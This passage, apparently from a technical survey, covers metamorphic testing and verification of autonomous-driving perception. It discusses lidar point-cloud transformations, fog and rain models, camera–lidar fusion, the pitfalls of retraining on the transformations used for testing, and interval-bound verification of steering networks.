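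Roberts and colleagues count the last two results as vulnerabilities because the software could not filter out the false points. But it is doubtful that these results violate a metamorphic relation. A real obstacle also produces a dense cluster of echoes across the lane, so stopping may well be correct for that input. The golden run is a fair reference only when the added points should make no difference, which is why Zhou and Sun kept theirs off the road.

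### Later tests of lidar perception

Later methods mostly change objects or the quality of the data instead of scattering points around the road. *LiRTest* (2022) applies geometric changes and simulated weather. Guo and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum that alters the content of recorded scans to test segmentation networks. MetaLiDAR has one relation for inserting an object, one for deleting an object, and one for moving or reshaping an object. It is one of the earlier tools related to *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), by Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues.

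SORBET, the tool in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024), makes much smaller changes, based on the sensor's specifications. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing* (2025), Speth, Trien and colleagues interviewed industry experts about defects in lidar data and derived seven transformations from their answers, so a safety engineer can trace each test back to a known problem.

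| Method | Change to the point cloud | What the relation requires | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Sun | Random points off the road | No obstacle disappears | Apollo's lidar perception |
| LiRTest | Geometric changes, weather | Boxes follow the change | 3D object detectors |
| Christian and colleagues | Altered objects in real scans | Classes of points follow the change | Segmentation networks |
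| MetaLiDAR | Insertion, deletion, movement | Boxes follow the change | Five object detectors |
| SORBET | Tiny changes based on the sensor's specifications | Detection hardly changes | Five detectors, one of them Apollo's |
| Speth and colleagues | Seven changes based on known defects | No box shifts across the edge of the car's lane | Five detectors, two datasets |

The results of these methods aren't comparable, since each uses its own detectors, changes and definition of failure. In perhaps the most surprising result, SORBET showed that removing only two points from a cloud could noticeably reduce detection performance, and that the errors carried over into the component that predicts where other road users will go.

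Two points can matter a great deal for a distant object, because a pedestrian at 80 metres returns only about five with the beam spacing from the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues obtained a relation from ChatGPT under which varying the density of the cloud should not fundamentally change which objects the system identifies. This is reasonable for the pedestrian with 87 points, but the relation needs a limit because thinning the cloud by half would leave the distant pedestrian with two or three points, which could just as well belong to a post.

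### Errors that cross the edge of the lane

Speth and colleagues ran about half a million tests, and roughly 48,000 failed under the usual rule, which compares boxes by IoU. At five minutes per failure, a person would need 4,000 hours to examine them all. Many of these failures also have no effect on safety, because IoU doesn't account for where the object is.

Their new oracles check whether the change to the point cloud shifts another road user's box into or out of the lane the car is expected to drive in. A shift into the lane may cause needless braking, but a shift out of it is more dangerous because the car may hit a vehicle that its perception system has wrongly placed outside its path.

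An invented example shows how this differs from IoU. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, so its edge is 1.75 metres from the centre. A parked car 1.8 metres wide extends into the lane, with its near side 1.6 metres from the centre. In the follow-up cloud, the detector places the car's near side 30 centimetres further out, at 1.9 metres.

| Object | Sideways shift | IoU | IoU of at least 0.5 | Lane rule |
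|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car at the edge of the lane | 0.3 m | 0.71 | Pass | Fail |
| Pedestrian 8 m from the lane, box 0.6 m wide | 0.3 m | 0.33 | Fail | Pass |

With the rule for shifts out of the lane, failures fell from 48,000 to 342, or about 1 in 1,500 tests. At five minutes each, a person could examine them all in less than 30 hours. The drop does not mean that the detectors became safer. As the parked car shows, the lane rule can also flag errors that pass the IoU check, so some of the 342 may not be among the 48,000.

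The remaining failures aren't necessarily harmless either. A pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road a second later, and a 30-centimetre error now could spoil the prediction. A box in the right place can also be dangerous if the system has misjudged the object's speed. An object that disappears has no second position to compare, so the tester must decide separately how to count it. The lane rule is therefore better for choosing which failures to examine first than for deciding which to ignore.

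The direction of an error matters within a single box, too. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide. One detector returns a box 1.3 metres wide that leaves out the side nearest the lane, and another returns one 2.5 metres wide that covers the whole car. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.72 with the true box, but only the first lets a planner steer into the car. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022) therefore divides the overlap by the area of the true box alone, and combines this ratio with measures of distance. On this ratio, the first box scores 0.72 and the second scores 1. In the experiments, the combined measure identified many unsafe detections that the standard accuracy score missed. The measure needs a label for every object, though a metamorphic test could use the box detected in the source cloud instead.

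### Fog, rain and snow in a point cloud

In the fog model for camera images, a share exp(−β*d*) of the light from an object at distance *d* reaches the lens. A laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, and the strength of its echo is roughly proportional to

ρ × exp(−2β*d*) / *d*²

Here ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects, and β is again the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, an object at 50 metres keeps 22% of its contrast in the picture, but its echo is only 5% as strong as it would be in clear air. The scanner records no point for the object if the echo is too weak to detect.

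Suppose a scanner can just detect a dark coat that reflects 10% of the light at 100 metres in clear air. The formula then gives these ranges:

| Surface | Clear air | Fog, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, 10% reflected | 100 m | 35 m |
| White van, 80% reflected | 283 m | 55 m |

The relation should not require the detector to find the dark coat at 50 metres in this fog, since the point cloud no longer contains it. A tester can restrict the relation to objects that keep a minimum number of points, for example 20. The scanner has then still measured the object, so a missed detection is more likely to be an error in the detector.

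Fog also adds points, because the droplets reflect light. The strongest of these echoes come from close to the scanner. For each pulse, a realistic simulation has to compare the object's weakened echo with the fog's echo and keep the stronger one. In rain, the wet road reflects much of the light forwards like a mirror, so points on the ground disappear, while the spray behind a lorry can look like a solid object. Snowflakes produce isolated points, mostly near the scanner. A program that deletes a fixed share of all points and scatters noise evenly through the scene gets both the losses and the additions wrong.

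*LiRTest* was the first of the methods in the table to include weather. Checking simulated weather requires real scans. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, provides one such dataset, with lidar scans of real water mist and smoke. A tester could compare simulated mist with real mist by the number of points at each distance and the strength of the echoes.

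### One object in two sensors

Many cars combine cameras with lidar, and a test of such a system has to alter both inputs in the same way. *MultiTest* (2024) does this by inserting an object into the image and the point cloud together, following physical rules.

When a tester inserts a car into both the point cloud and the camera image, the two positions must agree. Suppose the car is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left in the point cloud, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The car should then appear 1,000 × 2/20 = 100 pixels to the left of the image centre, and if it is 1.8 metres wide, it should be 90 pixels wide in the image. If the tester instead pastes it 130 pixels from the centre and makes it 120 pixels wide, the image shows a car about 15 metres away, while the point cloud places it at 20. A system that then reports two cars, or none, has received contradictory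 data, so the violation is not evidence of how it would handle a real car.

Occlusion can differ between the sensors because they are mounted at different heights. In the earlier example, a scanner at 1.8 metres could still measure the upper body of a pedestrian 30 metres away over the roof of an added car. A camera behind the windscreen, at 1.3 metres, is below that roof, and its line of sight over the roof is 1.9 metres high at the pedestrian. The added car must therefore hide a 1.7-metre pedestrian completely in the image, but only the part below 0.9 metres in the point cloud. Fog density β must also be the same in both inputs so that they represent the same weather.

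A simulator avoids much of this work because it produces every sensor's data from a single scene. Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested the camera-and-lidar system InterFuser in CARLA. One of their example relations requires the car to slow down when fog or rain reduces visibility. Their tool, CoCoMEGA, measures how badly each pair of drives violates a relation and searches for pairs with large and varied violations. It found more of these violations than the methods they compared it with, and experts judged that most represented real safety risks. However, the data from the two sensors is only as consistent as the simulator's models of them. If its fog changes the camera image but not the laser echoes, the system receives the same lidar data as it would in clear weather.

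### Losing one sensor

Combined sensors also allow a relation that a single sensor cannot have. If the camera fails, the system should still report the obstacles that the lidar measures. Let *c* be the image, *l* the point cloud and *D*(*c*, *l*) the set of detected obstacles. The tester replaces the image with an empty input and requires that

every obstacle in *D*(*c*, *l*) with at least *k* lidar points is also in *D*(empty, *l*)

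The minimum *k* excludes objects that only the camera could detect. The relation should compare positions and allow the class to change, because the lidar may be unable to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian. The relation requires nothing for traffic lights, since a point cloud contains no colours.

An empty camera input can be a black image or a missing signal, and the system may respond differently to each. A working camera also records a black image in a dark tunnel, so the system might treat the road as clear. If the signal is missing, the system can detect that the camera has failed. Developers should probably test both, because a dirty lens or a broken exposure control can produce a dark image without any error message.

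Some systems will violate this relation by design. To avoid braking for spray, developers may require the camera to confirm each lidar obstacle. Such a system drops every obstacle when the image goes black. The relation then exposes a conflict between two requirements, and the developers have to decide whether the system should rely on the lidar alone once the camera has failed.

A car that loses half its sensors should not continue at full speed, even if it still detects the same obstacles. Zhang and colleagues' list of relations for a traffic system includes one from ChatGPT under which missing sensor data should lead to a more cautious response. For a car, this can become an order relation in which its speed after losing a sensor must not be higher than before.

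### Data shared between vehicles

Cars that exchange sensor data can detect a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from one of them. They can share raw point clouds (early fusion), bounding boxes (late fusion), or the internal numbers that a network computes from the points (intermediate fusion). In each case the receiving car has to convert the other car's data to its own position and heading. If it misjudges the other car's heading by 1 degree, an object 50 metres from that car appears 0.87 metres to one side. For a vehicle 1.8 metres wide, this shift alone reduces the IoU to 0.35.

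A follow-up scene must therefore be consistent from several viewpoints. Guo and colleagues place each added car in a shared coordinate system, and V2XGen scans it separately from every participating vehicle. V2XGen also ensures that the added car is less than 90% hidden from at least one of the helping cars, since otherwise no system could reasonably detect it.

V2XGen's relation for an added object requires the system's output for the follow-up scene to match its output for the source scene plus the new object's box, within a tolerance based on average precision. To count errors, though, the tool loads the human labels of the recorded scene, updates them after each change and counts the labelled objects that the system misses. Like DeepTest, it doesn't count errors by the relation it starts from.

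Guo and colleagues tested six systems on recordings of real drives. The table shows the share of objects each system missed, for objects at least partly hidden from the receiving car and for those more than 50 metres away. V2XGen selected the tests either with a guided search or by keeping altered scenes at random.

| System | Hidden, guided | Hidden, random | Distant, guided | Distant, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
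| Early fusion | 39% | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Late fusion | 31% | 17% | 28% | 13% |
| V2VNet | 36% | 22% | 28% | 16% |
| V2X-ViT | 37% | 23% | 31% | 20% |
| AttFusion | 35% | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| F-Cooper | 45% | 27% | 38% | 27% |

The guided search was almost certain to do better because it keeps the scenes with the highest score, and the score rises with each hidden or distant object that the system misses. The random columns better indicate how often the systems fail on altered scenes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain errors in the vehicles' positions, so some misses may come from misaligned data.

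Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *META²V2V*, left the scene alone and disturbed the messages between vehicles in four ways. They then judged how the cars drove, using two relations. The soundness relation requires a car to perform better with perfect information than with disturbed information. The robustness relation requires the disturbance not to reduce performance too much. If *P* is a performance score, the two together amount to

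0 ≤ *P*(perfect) − *P*(disturbed) ≤ ε

A violation of the lower limit is stranger, because it means the car drove better with worse data. This can happen by luck, for example when a delayed message makes a car brake late and so avoid hitting a third vehicle. It can also mean that the system uses correct messages poorly. A search guided towards violations found 8.3 times as many soundness violations as random testing, and 2.3 times as many robustness violations.

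If a tie counts as a pass, a car that ignores all messages satisfies both relations, since its performance never changes. A tester can catch this failure by adding a third relation in which the source drive has no messages and the follow-up drive has correct ones. In a scene where a van hides a pedestrian from the car but not from its helper, the car should detect the pedestrian earlier in the follow-up drive.

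## Training on the same transformations that are used for testing

When a metamorphic test with random lidar points made Baidu's Apollo software stop detecting some obstacles, the developers suggested data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the training data. The testers agreed and added that the point clouds that had exposed the errors could be used for training. Data augmentation is a common response to a failed metamorphic test, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant way to make networks robust to altered images. But after such training, a better result on the same test is hard to interpret.

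In Apollo, a map filter should have removed the added points before they reached the neural network. If the filter let some through, retraining could make the network ignore them, and the software would then pass the test even though the filter was still faulty. The network would also have been trained only on randomly scattered points, whereas real spray often returns points in dense clusters.

### Learning the fog program

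A tester might require a network's steering angle to stay the same in fog, and use a program to add fog to the test images. If the developer then runs the same program on the training images and retrains the network, repeating the test mainly shows how well the network has learned to handle that program's fog.

Suppose the program is the uniform filter from the earlier example of the dark coat and the wall. The filter keeps 55% of every pixel's brightness and adds 90 levels of grey. A network can learn to undo this by subtracting 90 and dividing by 0.55, which brings the coat and the wall back almost to their original brightnesses of 50 and 110. A single layer can do this arithmetic.

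This correction is wrong for real fog, whose effect depends on distance. When visibility is about 100 metres, the physical model gives a brightness of about 167 for the coat and 180 for the wall at a distance of 50 metres. The learned correction changes these to 140 and 164, so the contrast is 24 levels instead of 60. The network could pass every test that uses the filter and still miss the pedestrian in real fog.

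### The training penalty and the test statistic

Developers can also put the relation directly into the training objective. For a steering network, they would minimise

average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + *w* × average of (*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*))²

Here *y* is the human driver's angle and *w* is a weight that the developers choose. The first term penalises errors on clear images. The second penalises any difference between the angles for the clear and the foggy image. A tester who wants to know how much fog affects the network might calculate

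average of (*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*))²

This is the second term of the training objective, calculated on test images instead of training images. Counting violations is a coarser version of the same measurement, because it records only whether each difference exceeds the tolerance.

Classifiers have a similar pair of formulas, one for testing and one for training. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined a "flip probability", which can be measured without labels. For noise, it is the share of noisy images that the network puts in a different class from the clean original. They also describe a training method from 2016 that pushes the class probabilities for a noisy image towards those for the clean one. Training uses the probabilities because a count of changed classes moves in jumps and so provides no useful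 gradient.

Ordinary data augmentation has no such penalty. It keeps the driver's angle as the label for the foggy image and minimises (*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *y*)², which is the error that DeepTest compares with its limit. Training and testing therefore overlap whether the tester compares two outputs or one output with a label.

A network can reduce the consistency penalty to zero by returning 0 degrees for every image. Only the first term of the objective prevents this. If half the roads need 5 degrees to the left and half need 5 to the right, the constant network has an average squared error of 25 on clear images.

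Even with both terms, the penalty can make the network steer worse in clear weather if the fog hides the road. Suppose the left and right bends look identical after the program adds fog. The network must then return the same angle for both foggy images, and the best choice is 0. On the clear images, training minimises (5 − *a*)² + *wa*², where *a* is the angle the network steers into the bend. The minimum is at *a* = 5/(1 + *w*), so with *w* = 1 the network steers only 2.5 degrees into a bend that needs 5. In a test, an invalid follow-up image like this would cause a false alarm instead.

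### DeepTest's retraining experiment

Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, the least accurate of their three steering networks. They added fog and rain to the images from one Udacity recording and put a random 66% of the altered images into the training set. They then tested the network on the other 34% and on the clear originals of that 34%.

| Test images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
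| Clear originals | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The error fell by 44% in synthetic fog and 46% in synthetic rain, with no loss of accuracy on clear images. The network could therefore learn to steer on images from these filters, including images it had not trained on. These results do not show that it would steer better in real fog, because the same filters produced the training and test images.

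The random split also makes the test easier than it looks, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. If each foggy frame had a 66% chance of going into the training set, there was a 1 − 0.34² = 88% chance that the set included at least one of a test frame's two neighbours. In about two thirds of cases, the training set would also contain the same frame with rain instead of fog. The network may therefore have learned the correct angles for this stretch of road.

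The results hint at this, because after retraining the error was lower in rain than on the same frames in clear weather. Rain does not make a road easier to read, so the difference probably arose because the new training images showed this road only with artificial rain or fog. Retraining Epoch on the clear versions of the same 66% would have been a useful control. If the errors in fog and rain had still fallen almost as far, most of the gain would have come from learning the road.

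### MetaOD's retraining experiment

Wang and Su trained the detector SSD MobileNet on 900 driving photographs for 200,000 steps. MetaOD then pasted objects into these photographs and produced 18,707 images on which the detector failed. Wang and Su continued the training in three ways, each for another 10,000 steps, and measured accuracy on 100 real photographs from a separate set.

| Images added to the 900 photographs | Mean average precision |
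|---|---|
| None | 9.3 |
| 900 images that had caused failures | 10.5 |
| 900 MetaOD images chosen without checking for failures | 8.6 |

The test photographs contained no pasted objects, so the detector could not score well just by recognising MetaOD's cut-outs. The experiment can therefore show whether training on metamorphic failures helps with ordinary driving scenes. The second and third rows have the same number of images, so comparing them separates the effect of choosing failures from the effect of adding synthetic images.

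But the experiment is much too small to settle either point. Mean average precision gives each of the ten categories the same weight, however rare it is. If the 100 photographs contained only two motorcycles and the detector found one more of them, with high confidence, the score for motorcycles could rise by 50 points and the mean by 5, compared with the reported gain of 1.2. Averaging the scores over the last 10,000 steps smooths out fluctuations during one training run but does not replace additional runs or test photographs. Wang and Su cite surveys in which one point counts as a significant improvement, but a one-point gain is weaker evidence on 100 photographs than on a large benchmark.

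The starting detector was also unusual because it had seen each of 900 photographs more than 10,000 times, with one pass through them taking 19 steps. Wang and Su suspect that the low score with unselected images came from overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely. Their labels may also have contributed, because they reused the boxes from each background photograph. Those boxes do not include the pasted object, so the training treated a correct detection of it as a mistake.

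MetaOD did not report whether the retrained detector violated the insertion relation less often, and it proposed further rounds of testing and retraining as future work. Its experiment therefore measures progress only on real photographs. DeepTest's experiment measures progress on the altered images, so its results do not cover real weather.

### Gains on similar alterations

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to prevent this circularity by asking researchers not to train on the alterations in their benchmark, ImageNet-C, and to state it clearly if they do. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of alteration to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five strengths each. Researchers may train on other alterations and use ordinary cropping and mirroring. One reason for the rule was an earlier finding that training on one kind of blur was not enough to make a network handle other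 kinds.

Leaving the exact test alterations out of training may not be enough, because the training alterations can still resemble them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested classifiers on motion blur after training them on images altered in other ways. Training on shifted, rotated or otherwise distorted images helped a great deal, while training on images with changed colours did not. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

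To measure this similarity, they ran clean and altered images through an image classifier and recorded how each alteration changed the activations in its last hidden layer. They defined the distance between a training method and a test alteration as the distance from the test alteration's average change to the closest of 100,000 samples from the training method. Across 512 training methods, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 alterations.

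To see what happens without the similarity, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new alterations and selected the ten least like ImageNet-C. They kept the new set about as hard as the old one for a network trained with only basic augmentation, which had error rates of 58.1% and 57.7% on the two sets. The table shows by how many percentage points each training method reduced error compared with that network.

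| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar alterations |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, improves performance on ImageNet-C about as much as AugMix, which combines many different alterations. On the new alterations, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of that improvement, while AugMix keeps more than half. Some of the benefit of augmentation therefore extends to new alterations, and it seems to extend further when the method is broad.

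### From synthetic changes to real ones

The new alterations were still computer-made. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared how 204 ImageNet classifiers performed on altered images and on unaltered photographs from new sources. More accurate classifiers usually do better on new photographs too, so the team measured how far each one exceeded the accuracy expected from its score on the standard test. By this measure, performance on altered images correlated only weakly (0.24) with performance on a newly collected ImageNet test set.

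Training on larger and more varied collections of real photographs helped most, though the gains were small and inconsistent. DeepAugment with AugMix also did well on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. These changes are very different from fog on a road, so the study is better evidence against assuming transfer in general than against a particular fog program. Mintun and colleagues suggest that transfer to real images also depends on similarity, which could explain why studies disagree about it.

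Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks on artificially altered street scenes and on ACDC's real recordings of bad weather and darkness. A network's average score on the 15 alterations predicted its score on the real images fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

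These results support using synthetic images to compare networks, at least for snow. But the networks were trained on ordinary street scenes, not on the test alterations, so the study does not show that the correlation holds once developers train on those alterations. Training on artificial snow could raise a network's score on artificial snow much more than its score on real snow.

Training on artificial weather can improve performance in real weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites work in which artificial fog improved segmentation of real foggy scenes, and artificial rain improved detection and segmentation in real rain. Real weather images may help more. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a model trained on clear images and real rain scored 35.9 on real rainy scenes, compared with 31.9 for one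 trained on clear images and generated rain. The model trained with generated rain was slightly ahead only at night (21.8 to 21.5) and in clear weather (31.8 to 31.7). Among the real images, snow and rain helped more with fog than foggy images did, so the weather shown in training images does not reliably indicate which conditions they will help with most.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) presents a program that generates fog using the physical model and an estimated distance for every pixel. People preferred its images to those of an established program in 93% of 440 comparisons. Detectors were trained first on the artificial fog and then on real fog. With the usual learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the network, the detectors retained patterns learned from the artificial images that made them perform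 worse in real fog. A learning rate ten times as high reduced this problem, and the best result was 1.2 points of mean average precision above training on real fog alone. Convincing images were therefore not enough to make the training transfer, and testing with the same artificial fog would not have revealed the problem.

### Building the relation in

Augmentation is still legitimate. If light fog must not change the steering angle, developers are supposed to build a network that meets this requirement, and they do so by training it. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2021) makes this case. For example, a photograph of a lion and its mirror image both show a lion. If the training set contains both with the same label, the network can learn that mirroring preserves the label, in addition to learning the two examples.

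They tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They replaced half of the training images with transformed copies of the other half, which kept the training set the same size, so no gain could come from having more images. The five relations covered rotating, shifting, scaling, mirroring and distorting the digits, with mirroring limited to 0, 1 and 8. For each relation, the classifier trained with it did significantly better on ordinary test digits than the one trained without it.

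Chen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it is weaker than the five significant results suggest. They report one setting for each relation, and the settings differ. Transformed copies made up 6% of 1,500 training images for rotation and 3% of 15,000 for shifting. If the team tried several settings and reported the successful ones, some of the results could be due to chance. They also don't report how much accuracy improved.

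The argument is most convincing for exact transformations. A program that mirrors an image produces its exact mirror image, so developers can train on some mirrored images and test on others. The test then shows whether the network has learned the relation well enough to apply it to new scenes. The same is true of rotating a lidar point cloud about the scanner. But a program that adds fog to images produces only one approximation of the fog in the requirement. Training on its output is still reasonable, but the test needs fog from another source.

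### Tests that the training has not seen

The simplest improvement is to split the data by recording instead of by frame. If the training images come from one road and the test images from another, the network cannot succeed by memorizing the road. This would have fixed one of the problems in DeepTest's experiment, but the training and test images would still have used the same filters.

Testers can also hold out whole families of transformations. Mintun and colleagues compare the transformations used in training to a training set and those used in testing to a test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 transformations and many training methods combine only about ten. They therefore recommend using dissimilar transformations for validation and testing. For example, developers could train with fog and changes in contrast, use blur to choose between versions of the network, and leave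 glare for the final test. The tester should measure how similar the families are, because families with different names can have similar effects, as frost and fog do. The held-out family must also be among the conditions the system has to handle.

For a requirement specifically about fog, testers can use a second fog generator that works differently from the first. If the developers trained with a physical model, the testers could use a generative network. *RealWeather* (2026), for example, adds weather with a model built for driving video, and can combine heavy snowfall with puddles on the road. Such generators make their own mistakes. When one of its training steps was left out, *RealWeather* could turn glare in a real image into unnatural precipitation. Two generators can also make the same mistake, for instance if both use the same network to estimate distances.

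Real recordings of the same place in clear weather and in fog do not require a generator, although the traffic differs between the two drives. They are an independent test only if the developers have not trained on them. Developers may have trained on a public dataset such as ACDC, which researchers use for both training and testing.

A tester can run several of these tests before and after retraining to find out where an improvement comes from. The violation rates in this example are invented.

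| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording, same fog program | 12% | 2% |
| New recording, same fog program | 12% | 4% |
| New recording, different fog program | 12% | 9% |
| Real fog and clear weather, same places | 12% | 10% |

The violation rate falls by 10 percentage points in the first test but by only 2 in real fog. Most of the improvement disappears when the fog program changes, so the network has mainly learned to handle the fog that program produces. A developer who ran only the first test would report that retraining had removed five sixths of the violations.

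A held-out test also loses its independence once developers start training on its failures. This can happen unintentionally when models are trained on huge collections of web images. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that such collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that a model has seen similar alterations before. The paper introduces six new kinds of distortion that are unlikely to appear on the web, and these proved difficult even for models such as Gemini and GPT-4o. However, a car's camera may never record such distortions, and a tester who needs evidence about fog still has to find fog images that the model has not trained on.

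## Proving a relation over a whole range of transformations

Testers can run a network on only a finite number of images. A steering network might output the same angle at ten tested levels of fog and a very different angle at a level between two of them. A proof can cover every level in an interval, but it requires an exact description of the fog, the interval and the images.

### From ten fog levels to every level

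The simplest proof combines ordinary tests with a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose an engineer has shown that a network's output angle changes by at most 0.2 degrees per percentage point of fog. A tester runs the network on one road image with fog added in steps of 5 points from 0% to 100%, and finds that every angle is within 0.5 degrees of the angle for the clear image. Any other fog level is at most 2.5 points from a tested one, so its angle is within 0.5 degrees of a tested angle and within 1 degree of the clear one. If the relation allows a tolerance of 1 degree, it holds for this image at every fog level.

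A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. An engineer can calculate one by multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer, but the result is usually far too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a change give a factor of 1,024, even if no image ever triggers all ten doublings. Most verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of networks, therefore calculate a range for the output directly. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer.

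### Two runs of one network

Because a metamorphic relation compares two runs of the network, a single run can't violate it. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements that relate several runs of a program.

Many verifiers accept only one network and one input. *CertiFair* (2022), a paper on fairness, describes a standard workaround, which is to join two copies of the network into a larger one that takes a pair of inputs and returns a pair of outputs. For fog, the joined network would take an image *x* and a fog level θ. One copy receives *x*. An extra layer adds the fog and passes *T*(*x*, θ) to the other copy, and a final layer subtracts one output angle from the other. The verifier then has to prove an ordinary bound, that this single output stays between −1 and 1. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using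 Hyperproperties* (2023) also uses small hand-built networks to describe the related inputs and the permitted outputs.

Joining the two copies of the network doubles the number of neurons, and the verifier has to track how the copies are related. If it calculates separately that each copy's output angle lies between −10 and 10 degrees, it can only prove that the two angles differ by at most 20 degrees, even if they are always equal.

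The second copy is unnecessary for a single recorded image. If the network returns 4 degrees for the clear image, the relation requires only that the angle stay between 3 and 5 degrees at every fog level. This is a property of one run, and most of the results below concern such properties.

### One image or all images

A proof for one recorded image is local, so it doesn't cover the next frame of the same video. A global proof covers every pair of related inputs.

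For classifiers, a global requirement is usually false as first written. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change switches the class. They therefore require the class to stay the same only if the network is confident about one of the inputs:

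if *x* and *x*′ are close and confidence(*x*) > κ, then class(*x*) = class(*x*′)

Their tool can also search for the lowest κ at which a network satisfies this. A steering angle with a tolerance doesn't have the same problem, because the angle can change gradually.

A global proof also needs a formal description of the inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a box, which sets a lowest and highest value for each input number. This suits a system that receives a few measurements, such as speed and distance. But a box that contains a photograph of a left-hand bend and one of a right-hand bend also contains every pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two. A box large enough for all road scenes would contain mostly noise, and a network that steers well on roads may violate the relation on that noise.

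One alternative is to describe the scenes with an image generator. A benchmark in the 2026 neural network verification competition joins a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The verifier needs ranges for only four numbers, rather than for every pixel: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine tools solved all 60 tasks, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The tasks required the output to stay close to a linear formula, but the same construction could be used for a metamorphic relation if the generator had an input for fog. The proofs cover every scene the generator can draw within the stated ranges, but not real taxiway scenes that it can't draw.

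### Bounding the output

A toy steering network with two pixels shows how a verifier calculates a range. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. The left pixel is 0.5 and the right one 0.3, and the transformation adds the same amount *b*, between 0 and 0.1, to both. The network has two neurons, each of which returns 0 instead of a negative number:

*h*₁ = max(0, left − right)
*h*₂ = max(0, left + right − 0.9)
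angle = 10*h*₁ + 5*h*₂

The original image gives an angle of 2 degrees, so with a tolerance of 1 degree, the verifier must prove that the angle stays between 1 and 3 degrees. Interval bound propagation replaces every number with its lowest and highest possible values. The table shows the result for the whole range of *b* and for each half.

| | *b* from 0 to 0.1 | *b* from 0 to 0.05 | *b* from 0.05 to 0.1 |
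|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| Right pixel | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| *h*₁ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Angle | 1 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 3 |

Over the whole range, the upper bound is 3.5 degrees and the proof fails, although the real angle never exceeds 2.5. The intervals include cases where the left pixel brightens while the right one stays dark, which the transformation never produces. Splitting the range in half makes the bounds tight enough for a proof. The verifier can also keep the pixels as formulas, 0.5 + *b* and 0.3 + *b*. Then *b* cancels out in *h*₁, and the verifier finds the true range of 2 to 2.5 degrees without splitting.

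Rotation is harder to verify because a rotated pixel doesn't follow a straight line. The program uses sines and cosines to find where the pixel came from, then mixes the nearest original pixels. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes verifying a network against rotation as intrinsically much harder than verifying it against small changes in pixel values.

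DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds two straight lines that bound each pixel's value as the rotation angle changes. It first rotates the image by a sample of angles and fits one line below the sampled values and one above. The pixel's value might still cross a line between two samples, so DeepG uses a limit on how fast the value can change to move the lines far enough apart to contain it at every angle in the range. A verifier then propagates these bounds through the network.

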